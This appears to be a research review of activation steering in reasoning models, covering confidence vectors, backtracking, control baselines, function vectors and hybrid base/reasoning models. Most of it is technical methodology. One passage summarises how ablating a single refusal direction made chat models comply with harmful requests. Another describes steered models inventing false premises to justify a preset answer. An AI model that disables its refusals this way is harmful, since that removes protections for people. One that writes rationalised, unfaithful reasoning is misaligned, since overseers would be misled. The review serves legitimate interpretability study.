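In Qwen, steering cut the chance of a backtracking word from 83% to about 13%, but raised the share of traces that ended soon afterwards only from 7% to about 22%. So the model usually kept reasoning without writing "Wait". An added sentence had much less effect on the next word and more on whether the model stopped, partly because two proposals in a row are common near the end of a trace. Steering a single token seems to affect the next word more than the decision to stop, which weakens the main result because it uses the next word as a stand-in for that decision.

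Hedging had a clear effect in the other direction. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a final proposal with a sentence such as "Perhaps the answer is 5", the chance of a backtracking word rose by 30 to 33 points in all three models. Steering away from confidence at half strength raised it by 23 to 31 points. Changing the wording of a proposal can therefore raise backtracking as much as fairly strong steering does, and a vector that only made the model hedge could still cause some backtracking through the hedged text the model writes.

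### Steering for longer

Cheng and colleagues steered every token after a proposal, which tests the vector's effect on more than the next word. They chose the steering strength separately for each model. When steering began at a proposal in the middle of a trace, adding the confidence vector shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens on average and reduced the number of later proposals by 4.2. Subtracting it added 2,511 tokens and 4.75 proposals. Accuracy changed by about one point or less.

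Comparing the extra tokens with the extra proposals gives an idea of what the model does when it continues.

| Vector subtracted | Model | Extra tokens | Extra proposals | Tokens per extra proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Olmo | 3,472 | 6.0 | 578 |
| Commitment | Olmo | 1,342 | 9.5 | 141 |
| Confidence | Qwen | 2,183 | 4.9 | 443 |
| Commitment | Qwen | 797 | 6.4 | 125 |
| Confidence | Distilled | 1,877 | 3.3 | 567 |
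| Commitment | Distilled | 3,193 | 4.7 | 675 |

In Olmo and Qwen, subtracting the commitment vector mostly made the model restate its answer after a short passage. Subtracting the confidence vector led to fewer proposals, with far more text for each. We would expect this difference if lower confidence made the model redo some of the work, while subtracting the commitment vector mainly added another "But". The evidence is indirect, because a few very long traces could raise the average and nobody checked what the extra text contained. The distilled model did not show this difference.

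The extra reasoning rarely corrected a mistake. Cheng and colleagues examined wrong proposals on problems that the model had solved in at least one attempt. Without steering, 16% or 17% of continuations reached the right answer. Steering towards lower confidence raised this to 18% or 19%, and steering towards higher confidence reduced it to between 11% and 15%. Lower confidence also made the models slightly more likely to abandon a right answer, with the rate rising from 9% to 13% in the distilled model. A fixed vector adds the same doubt to right and wrong answers, so a small net effect is unsurprising whatever the mechanism.

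Cheng and colleagues also steered weakly from the first token, because nobody knows in advance where the proposals will be. Traces became 15.2% shorter in Olmo, 8.4% in Qwen and 20.0% in the distilled model, and average accuracy fell by 2.3, 0.4 and 1.2 points respectively. Only Olmo's loss is clearly larger than chance would explain. Its score on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, a loss of six correct answers in 120 attempts. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering recovered most of the lost accuracy but undid at least half of the reduction in length. Cheng and colleagues suggest that raising a model's confidence too early stops it from checking steps that the rest of the solution depends on.

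### The direction in unsteered traces

If a model uses this direction when it isn't being steered, its activations should lie further along the direction at proposals where the model stops. Cheng and colleagues measured this with rank correlations, which are 0 when two quantities are unrelated. The highest possible value here is 0.87, because the model either stops or doesn't.

| Quantity compared | Olmo | Qwen | Distilled |
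|---|---|---|---|
| Position along the confidence vector, and stopping | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Stated confidence, and stopping | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Position along the confidence vector, and chance of a backtracking word | −0.68 | −0.60 | −0.46 |

In Olmo and Qwen, the direction predicts stopping better than the stated digit does, by the widest margin in traces with wrong answers. In those traces, the digit is nearly uncorrelated with stopping (0.09 in Olmo and −0.03 in Qwen), while the direction's correlations are 0.36 and 0.58.

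In the distilled model, the direction predicts the next word but not whether the model is about to stop. This is odd because a backtracking word almost never follows a last proposal, so a direction that predicts the word should usually predict stopping too. Perhaps the model also scores high on the direction at earlier proposals where it continues without a backtracking word. Small differences in the word's probability among the last proposals could also produce some of the correlation. In either case, the direction in this model looks more like a predictor of the next word than a state that controls commitment.

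Cheng and colleagues point out that Olmo and Qwen went through reinforcement learning, while the distilled model learned by imitation. That model may have learned to produce the word without the internal state behind it, but one distilled model is weak evidence for this.

### A second case, from confidence to abstention

A vector for stated confidence can also control another behaviour outside long reasoning. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence without telling them about the decision that would follow. In a later prompt, Kumaran showed each model its answer and had it choose between giving that answer to a user and saying "I don't know".

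Kumaran built two vectors for Gemma 4 31B. The first used activations recorded just after the answer and contrasted the 100 highest-rated answers with the 100 lowest-rated. The second contrasted answers with high and low token probability. Removing the first vector's component along the second left a direction specific to stated confidence. Steering towards low confidence along this direction, at the end of the later prompt, made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence made it abstain less often, but the effect was smaller, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering.

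The result comes from one model. In Gemma 3, the vectors for stated confidence and token probability had a cosine similarity of about 0.80, too high to separate their effects. In Gemma 4, the part specific to token probability also changed abstention, so stated confidence isn't the only quantity that affects abstention.

The state may represent the model's readiness to stand by an answer more than the chance that the answer is right. Kumaran tested how well stated confidence predicted whether a model would later keep or withhold an answer, and whether the answer was correct. Across four reasoning models and four benchmarks, it predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations. In Gemma 4, a simple classifier trained on the activations just after an answer scored 0.94 for predicting the later choice but only 0.66 for correctness, where 0.5 is chance and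 1 is perfect. If stated confidence does reflect this readiness, that would also explain why it affects backtracking so much and accuracy so little.

### Doubt, or words that sound doubtful

A fixed list of favoured words cannot explain both a lower digit after one prompt and "But" after another, so later layers must turn the same vector into different words depending on the context. But they might do this without any state that governs backtracking. A general direction for sounding doubtful could produce a low digit where a number is expected, a hedge in the middle of a proposal and "But" after it. Cheng and colleagues did find that steering changed the wording of regenerated proposals in this way. In one Olmo trace, the unsteered model proposed 107 and began to question it, while the steered model wrote that it would go with 107.

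Models do seem to have a direction for verbal uncertainty. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, built a difference-of-means vector from questions that a model answered in uncertain or confident language. The vector controlled how uncertain the answers sounded, including on datasets that weren't used to build it. But how uncertain the answers sounded did not always closely track how much their meaning varied when the model was sampled several times. In a Llama model, the correlation between the two was 0.59 on one set of factual questions, 0.38 on another and 0.05 on a third.

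*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) finds similar transfer with twenty uncertainty features in Qwen3-4B. The features were chosen on one kind of text, but they also made the model sound less certain about probable and improbable events.

The direction could control an even broader range of behaviours. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, identified the main direction along which a Qwen model's activations varied as it supported or opposed statements about values. Steering along this direction also changed how the model judged the sentiment of headlines and whether it accepted factual claims. When they steered it towards false answers, the model often invented reasons to match, such as that "i" comes before "h" in the alphabet. The same steering had no significant effect on choices between neutral words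 like "apple" and "banana".

A direction for approval could also explain the backtracking results. Olmo's confidence vector promotes words such as "flawless" and "superior" on one side and "questionable" and "unfortunately" on the other, which are about good and bad as much as certain and uncertain. Testing whether a vector built from value judgements also changes backtracking would show how specific the confidence vector is.

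Some results are harder to explain by tone alone. Kumaran and colleagues, who studied how models compute stated confidence, checked that none of the answers contained hedging words, so their confidence vectors couldn't have come from hedges. When they replaced the activation just after a confident answer with one from an unconfident answer to another question, the stated confidence fell. They found the same with a reasoning model, Magistral Small. The model had computed something about the answer before any prompt asked it to express doubt.

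*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports that activations at that position also predict which errors a model will detect, beyond what its stated confidence predicts, and which of them it can correct.

For Olmo and Qwen, a shared upstream state seems the better explanation. In both models, the confidence direction tracks stopping even when no steering is applied, including where the stated digit doesn't, and lowering confidence produces long stretches of further work, not just more connectives. It is still unclear whether this state is best described as confidence, approval or readiness to commit. For the distilled model, a direction that makes doubtful words more likely explains the evidence at least as well as a shared state does.

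Two tests suggested earlier for other vectors would help decide between these readings. The first is to block the usual backtracking words while subtracting the confidence vector. The second is to check whether activations in an unsteered trace move towards low confidence after a mistake.

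## Comparisons with other vectors and with the model's own activations

The claim that a vector controls backtracking can mean three different things:

- Adding the vector changes how often the model backtracks.
- The vector does this more than other vectors of the same length.
- Later layers use the edited activation as they would use the model's own activation when it backtracks without steering.

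Counting backtracks tests only whether the vector has an effect, and comparing it with other vectors tests whether its direction matters. But a vector can have a strong and specific effect without resembling anything the model normally computes. Researchers need a different kind of experiment to show that later layers process the edited activations as they process the model's own.

### Random vectors of the same length

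Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations changes its output, so the simplest comparison is with a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, so it disturbs the activations while barely moving them in the steering direction.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared steering vectors with random vectors of the same length in four chat models, for seven behaviours including flattery, refusal and hallucination. Each test question had two possible answers, and the score was the share of probability on the answer that showed the behaviour. Over 109 steering settings, the steering vectors moved that share by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction, while the random vectors produced almost no change on average.

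The average effect of random vectors can hide large individual effects, because a random vector and its negative are equally likely, and small pushes in opposite directions have roughly opposite effects. If half the random vectors raised the score by 0.1 and half lowered it by 0.1, their average effect would be zero. The spread of the random results is more informative. Raj compared each steering vector with the spread of 20 random ones, but treats this comparison only as a description, because 20 draws give little information about the extremes.

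Random vectors can also have a consistent effect. In a story experiment with the model OLMo, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that a random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 at twice that strength. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar effect when Gemma-3-12B rates text. In one test, the real vectors raised the rating from 3.48 to 3.82. Across all the tests that carried vectors from one judging task to another, random vectors of equal length lowered the rating in all 20 runs. The real vectors clearly outperformed the random ones in both papers, but comparing them only with the unsteered model would have mixed the vector's own effect with that of a general disturbance. The same could happen with backtracking, since even random noise makes backtracking words slightly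 more frequent.

When Raj had the models write free text, adding the hallucination vector and subtracting it both raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. Because the score rose in both cases, the effect looks more like damage to the models' output than control over hallucination.

Sometimes a steering vector's apparent effect can't be distinguished from that of random vectors. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, recorded Qwen3-14B's activations on three benchmarks meant to represent deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation). A simple classifier distinguished the three perfectly. But steering with vectors built from the differences gave 40.0% on the study's accuracy measure, against an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions. The reported p-value of 0.286 is 6/21, which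 means five of the 20 random directions did at least as well.

Sahoo and colleagues also removed whatever a linear model could predict from the benchmark, number of options and response length. The classifier's accuracy then fell to chance, but this was inevitable because each type of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so removing information about the benchmark also removed the label. The steering comparison is better evidence that the separation had little to do with how the model reasons.

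### Shuffled labels

A steering vector can outperform random vectors fairly easily, because a difference of means tends to lie along directions that the model uses. Raj therefore added two stricter controls. One used the same pairs of examples but randomly swapped the members within pairs before averaging. The other used random vectors that disrupted predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did. Both controls had average effects close to zero.

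Shuffling has a weakness, though. Suppose the difference within each pair is a shared vector d of length 1 plus noise of length b. After random swaps in N pairs, the average is roughly

(z/√N)·d + (noise of length b/√N)

where z is a random number, typically around 1 or −1. Both parts shrink at the same rate. When researchers scale the average back up to full length, its cosine similarity with d is therefore about z/√(z² + b²). With b = 1 and z = 1, that is 0.71. The control vector is then mostly the steering vector it was supposed to be compared with, and for negative z it is mostly the reverse.

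In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found that a quarter of their shuffled vectors for Qwen3-14B had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one. The more similar a shuffled vector was, the stronger its effect (a correlation of 0.94), and every shuffled vector that beat the real vector's average effect had a similarity above 0.80. If some shuffled vectors do as well as the real one, researchers should check whether they are near copies before concluding that the direction doesn't matter.

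None of these controls rules out a token-level artefact, because a vector aligned with the unembedding direction for "Wait" would easily beat random vectors at producing "Wait".

### Editing a state that the model has written

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested how later layers use an edit. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a list of moves and write down the state after each one. A state has two visible bits, which depend only on which moves have occurred, and one hidden bit, which also depends on their order. The rules came in two versions, based on the mathematical groups Q8 and D8.

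Suppose the model has just written the visible bits 11 and the hidden bit 1. From this state, move A keeps the hidden bit and move B flips it. The researchers now edit the activation at the written hidden bit so that it looks like the activation for a 0, but leave the text alone. The next hidden bit should then be as follows:

| Next move | If the edit has no effect | If the model computes from the edited state | If the edit only promotes "0" |
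|---|---|---|---|
| A (keeps the bit) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B (flips the bit) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Move A alone can't distinguish a changed state from a push towards "0", because the model writes "0" in both cases. With move B, the model writes "1" only if it applies the move to the edited state.

The edit itself is a difference of means:

z′ = z + P(average activation for the edited state − average activation for the original state)

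Here z is the activation at layer 12 of 28, and P keeps only the part in 16 directions associated with the hidden bit. Unlike most steering vectors, this one is the size of a naturally occurring difference between two states.

Under this edit, the model's next hidden bit agreed with the edited state 80% of the time in Q8 and 91% in D8. With control edits in 16 random directions, or outside the 16 chosen ones, agreement was about 2%. The random control may be weak. If it projects the same difference onto 16 of the 3,584 dimensions, as the description suggests, the edit would be only about 7% as long as the full difference. How the result changes with the next move is better evidence.

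In Mistral-7B the agreement was 93% and 94%. Agreement stayed at chance in models without this training and in models trained to write only the final state. The edit therefore seems to have worked because the model was trained to write intermediate states.

### Checking that the edit doesn't supply the answer

For the move-swap control, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and changed the move that followed. In the example, replacing A with B should change the next bit from 0 to 1. They measured the probability of the bit that the actual move gives, minus the probability of the bit that the other move would give. The difference was 0.57 in Q8 and 0.68 in D8, where 0 would mean the move made no difference.

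The edit could still contain an already computed answer, because the prompt lists all the moves before the model writes any states. The activation at one state might therefore already include the next state. The conflicting-continuation control tests this by copying in an activation from another trace, where the model was in the edited state but the next move was different.

Suppose the hidden bit in the other trace was 0 and the next move was B, so the next bit was 1. Shih and colleagues insert the activation from that trace into one where the next move is A. The model would output 1 if it copied the answer and 0 if it applied A to the copied state. It followed the current move on 80% of items in Q8 and 90% in D8.

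The edit also worked when the model wrote its own trace, though less reliably in Q8. Among traces that were correct up to the edited token, the next bit followed the edit 90% of the time in D8 and 66% in Q8, below the 70% pass mark the researchers had set. The final answer matched the edited state in 85% of cases in D8 and 72% in Q8.

These experiments show convincingly that an activation edit can change the value a model uses in its computation. However, the model had already written that value, so the edit makes later layers compute as if a written 1 were a 0. Doubt about an approach, by contrast, may never appear in the text, and no known rule determines what the model must write next when such doubt is present.

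In a comparable experiment on backtracking, researchers could edit the model's confidence in one step at a time. If the model then returned to whichever step they edited, a general increase in the probability of "Wait" would be a poor explanation.

### Blocking the route from the edit to the answer

Shih and colleagues also looked for the attention connections that carry the edit to the next prediction. They measured its effect as

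selectivity = P(next bit follows the edited state) − P(next bit follows the original state)

In Q8, blocking one connection at layer 22, from the written hidden bit to the next prediction, cut selectivity from 0.595 to 0.035. Blocking a matched connection from the visible bits had almost no effect. In D8, the most important connection accounted for only 24% of selectivity, and four connections together accounted for 69%.

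The 94% reduction reported for Q8 probably overstates how much of the effect passes through that connection. A selectivity of 0 means the prediction is evenly split between the two states. When an edit has no effect, the model almost always follows the original state, and the control edits imply a selectivity of about 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96. Some of the edit's influence therefore seems to survive the block.

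The block also did little harm to ordinary predictions, which were still right about 80% of the time, so the model apparently has another way to find the next bit. A connection can therefore matter to an edit's effect without being essential for the behaviour, and the same could be true of a steering vector.

### Function vectors and changes of natural size

The second half of the study examines function vectors, which make a model perform a task without usable examples in the prompt. For English-to-Spanish translation, Shih and colleagues gave the model ten word pairs, such as "dog" and "perro", followed by a new word. They also made shuffled prompts, with the same words in the wrong pairs. They copied attention heads' outputs from correct prompts into shuffled ones and identified the heads whose outputs most raised the probability of the right answer. The function vector is the sum of those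 heads' average outputs over 45 correct prompts.

Adding the vector at the last token of a shuffled prompt made the right answer more likely. If the vector recreates the state that a correct prompt produces at that layer, two simpler interventions should work as well. One copies the activation from the matching correct prompt at that layer, and the other adds the function vector, scaled to the length of the difference between the two prompts' activations.

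Shih and colleagues set the reference score of 1 by copying the correct-prompt activations at every remaining layer, which gave the right answer on all 64 test prompts. In the table, 0 means no improvement over the shuffled prompt. The last four rows use vectors with the same length as the function vector at its working strength.

| Change at the last token | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
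|---|---|---|
| Function vector, working strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Correct-prompt activation, one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| This prompt's natural difference, enlarged | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural difference, enlarged | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for another task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector | 0.175 | −0.316 |

At working strength, the function vector was 77 times as long as the median natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Both natural-size interventions had almost no effect, so the vector doesn't work by recreating the model's usual activation at that layer.

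The effect in Llama is specific to the function vector. Qwen gains about as much from three other vectors, including one for a different task, so its gain can't depend on information about past tenses in particular. But a random vector has a much smaller effect, and length alone can't explain the gain.

The natural-size result can also be read as a weak effect rather than no effect. In Qwen, a vector 77 times shorter had an effect about 75 times smaller, roughly as expected if the effect is proportional to the vector's length.

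The choice of layer may also matter. The heads that supplied the vectors are in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, but Shih and colleagues added the vectors at layers 7 and 8. In a normal run, much of the task information may not have reached the last token by then. If so, copying the activation at layer 7 would fail even if later layers use a state much like the function vector. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not rule out states stored elsewhere or built in later layers.

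They also built a function vector for the Q8 task. It produced the intended next state in 64% of new examples, compared with 80% for the direct edit. But the two changes had a cosine similarity of only 0.25, and at most 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16 directions of the direct edit. Two edits can therefore succeed at similar rates while changing the activation in quite different ways.

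### Taking the vector away again

Because the vector stays in the residual stream, Shih and colleagues could add it at one layer and subtract it at a later one. The effect would survive the subtraction if the layers in between had already turned the vector into a lasting change of state. They found no sign of such a change early in the network. In all 14 cases they tested, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late, at layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. By those layers, comparison vectors had also begun to affect the answer.

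They also gave the answers arbitrary labels and swapped which label was correct. The unsteered models mostly followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not. The vectors therefore don't carry a general signal for "the correct answer".

Adding a backtracking vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one would also be a useful test. If the vector changes the model's internal representation of doubt within a few layers, subtracting it after those layers should leave some of the extra backtracking in place. If the vector itself has to reach the output, the extra backtracking should disappear.

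### How strong steering is in reasoning studies

The function-vector tasks end after a word or two, so their results may not apply to steering in long reasoning, but they show why a vector's size relative to the natural difference between two conditions matters. Studies of reasoning models usually compare the vector's size with that of the whole activation instead. Venhoff and colleagues scaled their vectors to the length of an average activation, and Cheng and colleagues did the same at full strength.

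These two comparisons can give very different results. Suppose an activation has length 100 and the average activations with and without backtracking differ by 10. A steering vector of length 100 is then as long as the activation but ten times as long as the natural difference. Activations usually have a large part in common, so vectors at these strengths are probably well outside the natural range, though how far outside depends on the layer and the contrast set. Hu and colleagues' method changes the activation less, because it removes only part of what the activation already contains.

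Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, measure steering strength in units of the natural difference, so their vector at strength 1 moves the average activation without a behaviour to the average with it. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at five neighbouring layers, so the total push was larger than it would have been at a single layer.

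One of their vectors, which represented whether a conversation was high-stakes, changed the model's judgements much more easily than its replies. On a set of real conversations unlike the training data, steering at strength 1 closed 72% of the gap in the model's own yes-or-no judgement of the stakes, and strength 2 overshot it. But a judge model's rating of how strongly the replies showed the behaviour rose only from 1.7 to at most 2.4 out of 10.

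With a vector for flattery, the two measures moved in opposite directions. At strength 1, the judge's rating of the replies rose from about 1 to more than 9, but the model became less likely to judge a candid reply as flattering, when the vector was meant to make this more likely. The model's text also became much less coherent. If the vector had only raised one internal quantity behind both measures, they should have risen together.

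Detection and steering also worked best at different layers for two behaviours. The high-stakes behaviour was easiest to detect at layer 20 and flattery at layer 19, but steering worked best at layers 6 to 10 for both. For deception, the best layer for detection was within the best range for steering. A layer where activations predict backtracking therefore may not be the best layer for steering it.

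### Adding a direction and removing it

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for doing both in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Adding one direction made chat models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them stop refusing harmful ones. Directional ablation, the removal method, subtracts an activation's whole component along the direction, as Hu and colleagues' rule does when α is 0. If the direction r is (1, 0), an activation of (5, 1) becomes (0, 1).

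Zero isn't always a neutral value. Suppose activations average 5 along r before a backtrack and 3 elsewhere. Setting the component to 0 puts it further from its usual value of 3 than the original 5 was. If backtracking then stops, the cause might be the unusual value rather than the loss of a signal. Setting the component to 3 would avoid this problem.

A negative result can mislead too, because another signal may trigger the backtrack instead.

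A direction can pass both tests and still represent only a word, not an internal state. Suppose r is the direction the unembedding matrix uses to score "Wait". Adding r at the last layer produces more backtracks that start with that word, and removing r takes away whatever had raised the word's score. This makes r both sufficient and necessary for such backtracks.

### Steering an answer chosen before the reasoning

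A model can also produce reasoning to fit an answer it has already chosen. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied this in five chat models that reasoned step by step about yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They recorded the activation just before the reasoning began and subtracted the average for questions the model went on to answer "no" from the average for those it answered "yes".

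On three of the four tasks, this direction ranked a random "yes" question above a random "no" question at least 80% of the time. It did less well on logical deduction, where step-by-step reasoning usually helps more. The reasoning often seemed unnecessary, since replacing it with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task.

Cox and colleagues then added the vector at every token after the prompt, at up to 20 times the original difference. In every combination, it changed more answers than perpendicular random vectors of the same length. The random vectors still changed up to about half the answers, as we would expect if strong steering left a model guessing between two options. Changing 50% of answers would therefore be poor evidence that a vector controls the answer.

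The steered models produced two kinds of faulty reasoning. In confabulation, the model generates a false premise that supports the new answer. For example, one model output the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player as the reason for calling a sentence about him plausible. In non-entailment, the premises are true but don't support the conclusion. Another model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called that same statement implausible.

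In a sample of 200 steered traces with wrong answers, a judge model labelled 108 as combining false premises with an unsupported conclusion, 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. It labelled the other five as sound, which must be a mistake, since sound reasoning wouldn't lead to a wrong answer. When it judged the same traces again, it gave 81.5% of them the same label.

Cox and colleagues take non-entailment as evidence that the vector can change the answer without going through the written reasoning. But they also added the vector at the answer tokens, so it might simply have made "yes" or "no" more likely there. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins.

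Confabulation is harder to explain by a boost at the answer, because the reasoning changes before the model reaches the answer. But a vector that promotes certain words could still cause it. Under the logit lens, many of the vectors promoted words such as "impossible", "unlikely" or "inappropriate". Making these words more or less likely throughout the reasoning could lead a model to write premises that fit them.

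Backtracking has a similar problem. A steered model may write "Wait" and then point out a nonexistent mistake, whether the vector increased its doubt or only made the word more likely. A convincing reason after "Wait" is therefore weak evidence that the model was in doubt before it wrote the word.

The result may not carry over to reasoning models. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the vector had a negligible effect compared with random ones, even on the task where the direction predicted the answer well. They suggest that reasoning models depend less on the early answer and more on what they write. This explanation fits with training that rewards reasoning for leading to right answers, but the evidence comes from one model.

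### When a difference of means is reliable

A difference of means always yields a vector, even if the examples have no consistent difference. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked at how well the individual examples agree. If the difference within each of two pairs is (2, 0), the average is also (2, 0), and both differences point along it. The differences (4, 3) and (0, −3) have the same average, but their cosine similarities with it are only 0.8 and 0. Across 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 chat model, better agreement predicted more reliable steering.

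*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* measures how far apart the two sets are compared with the variation within them:

separation = (length of v)² / (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it)

If v is (2, 0) and both numbers have a variance of 1 in both sets, the separation is 4/4 = 1, and it falls to 4/16 = 0.25 if the variances are 4. Across six chat models and 38 datasets, separation correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the model's choices responded to steering. The relationship remained after adjusting for dataset or layer.

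The same paper used artificial activations with a known direction to find out why. Separation had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched that direction, so high separation is a good sign that a vector has captured a consistent difference between the two sets.

Good separation between two contrast sets doesn't tell us what the difference between them is. In the artificial data, the "true" direction was defined as whatever distinguished one set from the other. A contrast set sorted by "Wait" could separate very well because the model is about to produce that word in every example on one side. The benchmarks that Sahoo and colleagues used were also perfectly separable, but steering along the differences did no better than chance would explain.

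The link between separation and steering is also only a correlation. Another property could cause both, such as how closely a behaviour is tied to a few words. *Signatures of Steerability* makes a similar point about unknown causes. Its tests also used multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to produce a preference for certain answer words. To test whether separation affects steering, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the behaviour, the wording and the length of the vector the same.

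Activations may also contain information that difference-of-means steering can't use. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, a small trained network could recover the next item in sequences such as days of the week from Gemma-2-2B's layer 5 activations with more than 90% accuracy. Difference-of-means steering, however, works only in the late layers. The paper suggests that the early layers store this information in a form that a single direction doesn't capture.

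Several vectors can steer a behaviour about equally well, which makes it harder to call any of them the model's representation of that behaviour. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from different kinds of prompt, and the vectors performed similarly even though they pointed in clearly different directions.

Conversely, almost identical vectors can behave differently. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in which a small change to a steering vector has an unusually large and erratic effect on the next word. These directions made up only 1% to 5% of a typical vector's squared length. Removing 5% leaves a vector with a cosine similarity of √0.95, or about 0.975, to the original. The cleaned vectors beat the originals in all 25 comparisons of generated text.

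A backtracking vector could therefore lie almost entirely along a direction for doubt and still work mainly by making the word "Wait" more likely. Suppose 95% of its squared length lies along a doubt direction that has no effect on later layers, and 5% along a direction that raises the score of "Wait" by 5 per unit of length. If the vector has length 1, the second component adds √0.05 × 5, or about 1.1, to the score. This would raise the probability of "Wait" from 5% to about 14%, even though the vector has a cosine similarity of 0.975 with the doubt direction.

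## Rebuilding reasoning behaviour in a base model

Most of the experiments so far steer models that already reason at length. Researchers can also add vectors to a base model and measure how much of the reasoning model's performance this recovers. If a few vectors, added at the right moments, recover most of it, the base model probably had the necessary abilities already. A vector contains only a few thousand numbers, far too few to encode algebra the model hasn't learned.

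This argument is about the base model's abilities and doesn't show how the vectors work. A base model might be able to check its work but rarely start a sentence that leads it to do so. A vector could help by changing an internal state or just supplying the opening word.

The main evidence comes from *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (ICML 2026), in which Venhoff and colleagues build hybrid models. The base model generates the text, and the reasoning model determines when to steer it.

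### Finding the behaviours and training the vectors

Venhoff and colleagues identified behaviours by training small autoencoders on the average activation of each sentence in a reasoning model's traces, rather than choosing the behaviours by hand. The October 2025 version of their paper used about 430,000 sentences, written in answer to questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. Each autoencoder had 5 to 50 features, at most three of which could be active for one sentence, so it sorted the sentences into groups. OpenAI's o4-mini then named each group from examples.

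This gave 15 categories for DeepSeek's distilled Llama-8B, including planning next steps, numeric calculation and verifying intermediate steps. The example given for verification is "Wait, but hold on, is that correct?" Some categories may therefore depend heavily on wording. The tests of autoencoder features have already shown this weakness.

The autoencoder directions describe how sentences vary, and adding them to a base model need not produce the behaviour. Venhoff and colleagues therefore trained a separate steering vector for each category. They gave the base model the text before a sentence of that category and adjusted the vector to minimise

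loss = −average of log p(next token of the reasoning model's sentence)

where p is the steered base model's probability. Suppose the sentence opens with "Wait" and the base model gives that word a probability of 1%. The loss on this token is 4.6. A vector that raises the probability to 20% cuts the loss to 1.6, and the reduction is the same whether the vector boosts "Wait" directly or makes the model doubt its last step. Training rewards the vector for predicting the right words by any route.

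The choice of examples adds to this concern. For each category, the October version took the 8,192 sentences that activated the feature most and kept the 2,048 that the base model predicted least well. This concentrates training on words the base model wouldn't have produced, though it is a sensible way to find sentences on which a vector can help.

### How the hybrid model writes one token

Suppose the hybrid model has just written "So x = 7." In the 2026 version, the next token comes about as follows:

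1. The base model and the reasoning model both read the problem and everything written so far, and each predicts the next token.
2. If they agree, the base model's token goes into the text without any steering.
3. If they disagree, a classifier reads the reasoning model's activations and picks the category that fits best, such as verifying an intermediate step.
4. The program adds that category's vector to the base model's residual stream. The base model's later layers run again, and the token they now favour goes into the text.
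5. Both models read the longer text, and the process repeats.

The base model's weights never change, and its later layers determine the exact word. But the reasoning model also processes the text at every step and influences where the program steers and which vector it uses. A hybrid model's score therefore never measures what the base model can do alone.

The reasoning model had even more influence in the October version, where the program tried each vector at several strengths and kept the token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. With the smaller base models, the program also varied how many earlier tokens received the vector, which gave 50 combinations.

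An appendix reports that the hybrids of three smaller models scored below the unsteered base model in four of six tests when they used only six strengths, applied to all tokens. With all 50 combinations, accuracy rose in every test, by 3.4 to 8.8 points. Part of the improvement probably came from weaker steering, which did less damage. The rest could have come from giving the reasoning model more words to choose from.

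### Results for nine pairs of models

Venhoff and colleagues measure success by the gap recovered, which is the share of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models that the hybrid closes.

The 2026 version covers nine pairs of a base model and a reasoning model. Four of the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning, four with distillation, and one with a mixture. The hybrids recovered roughly 76% of the gap for reinforcement learning, while steering about 5% to 12% of tokens, but only 11% for distillation. The 11% apparently includes the mixed model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, since the four distilled pairs alone average about 8.5%.

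Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms the base model already has, while distillation adds new ones. As further support, they report that the category vectors reached a much lower loss when the categories came from models trained purely by reinforcement learning.

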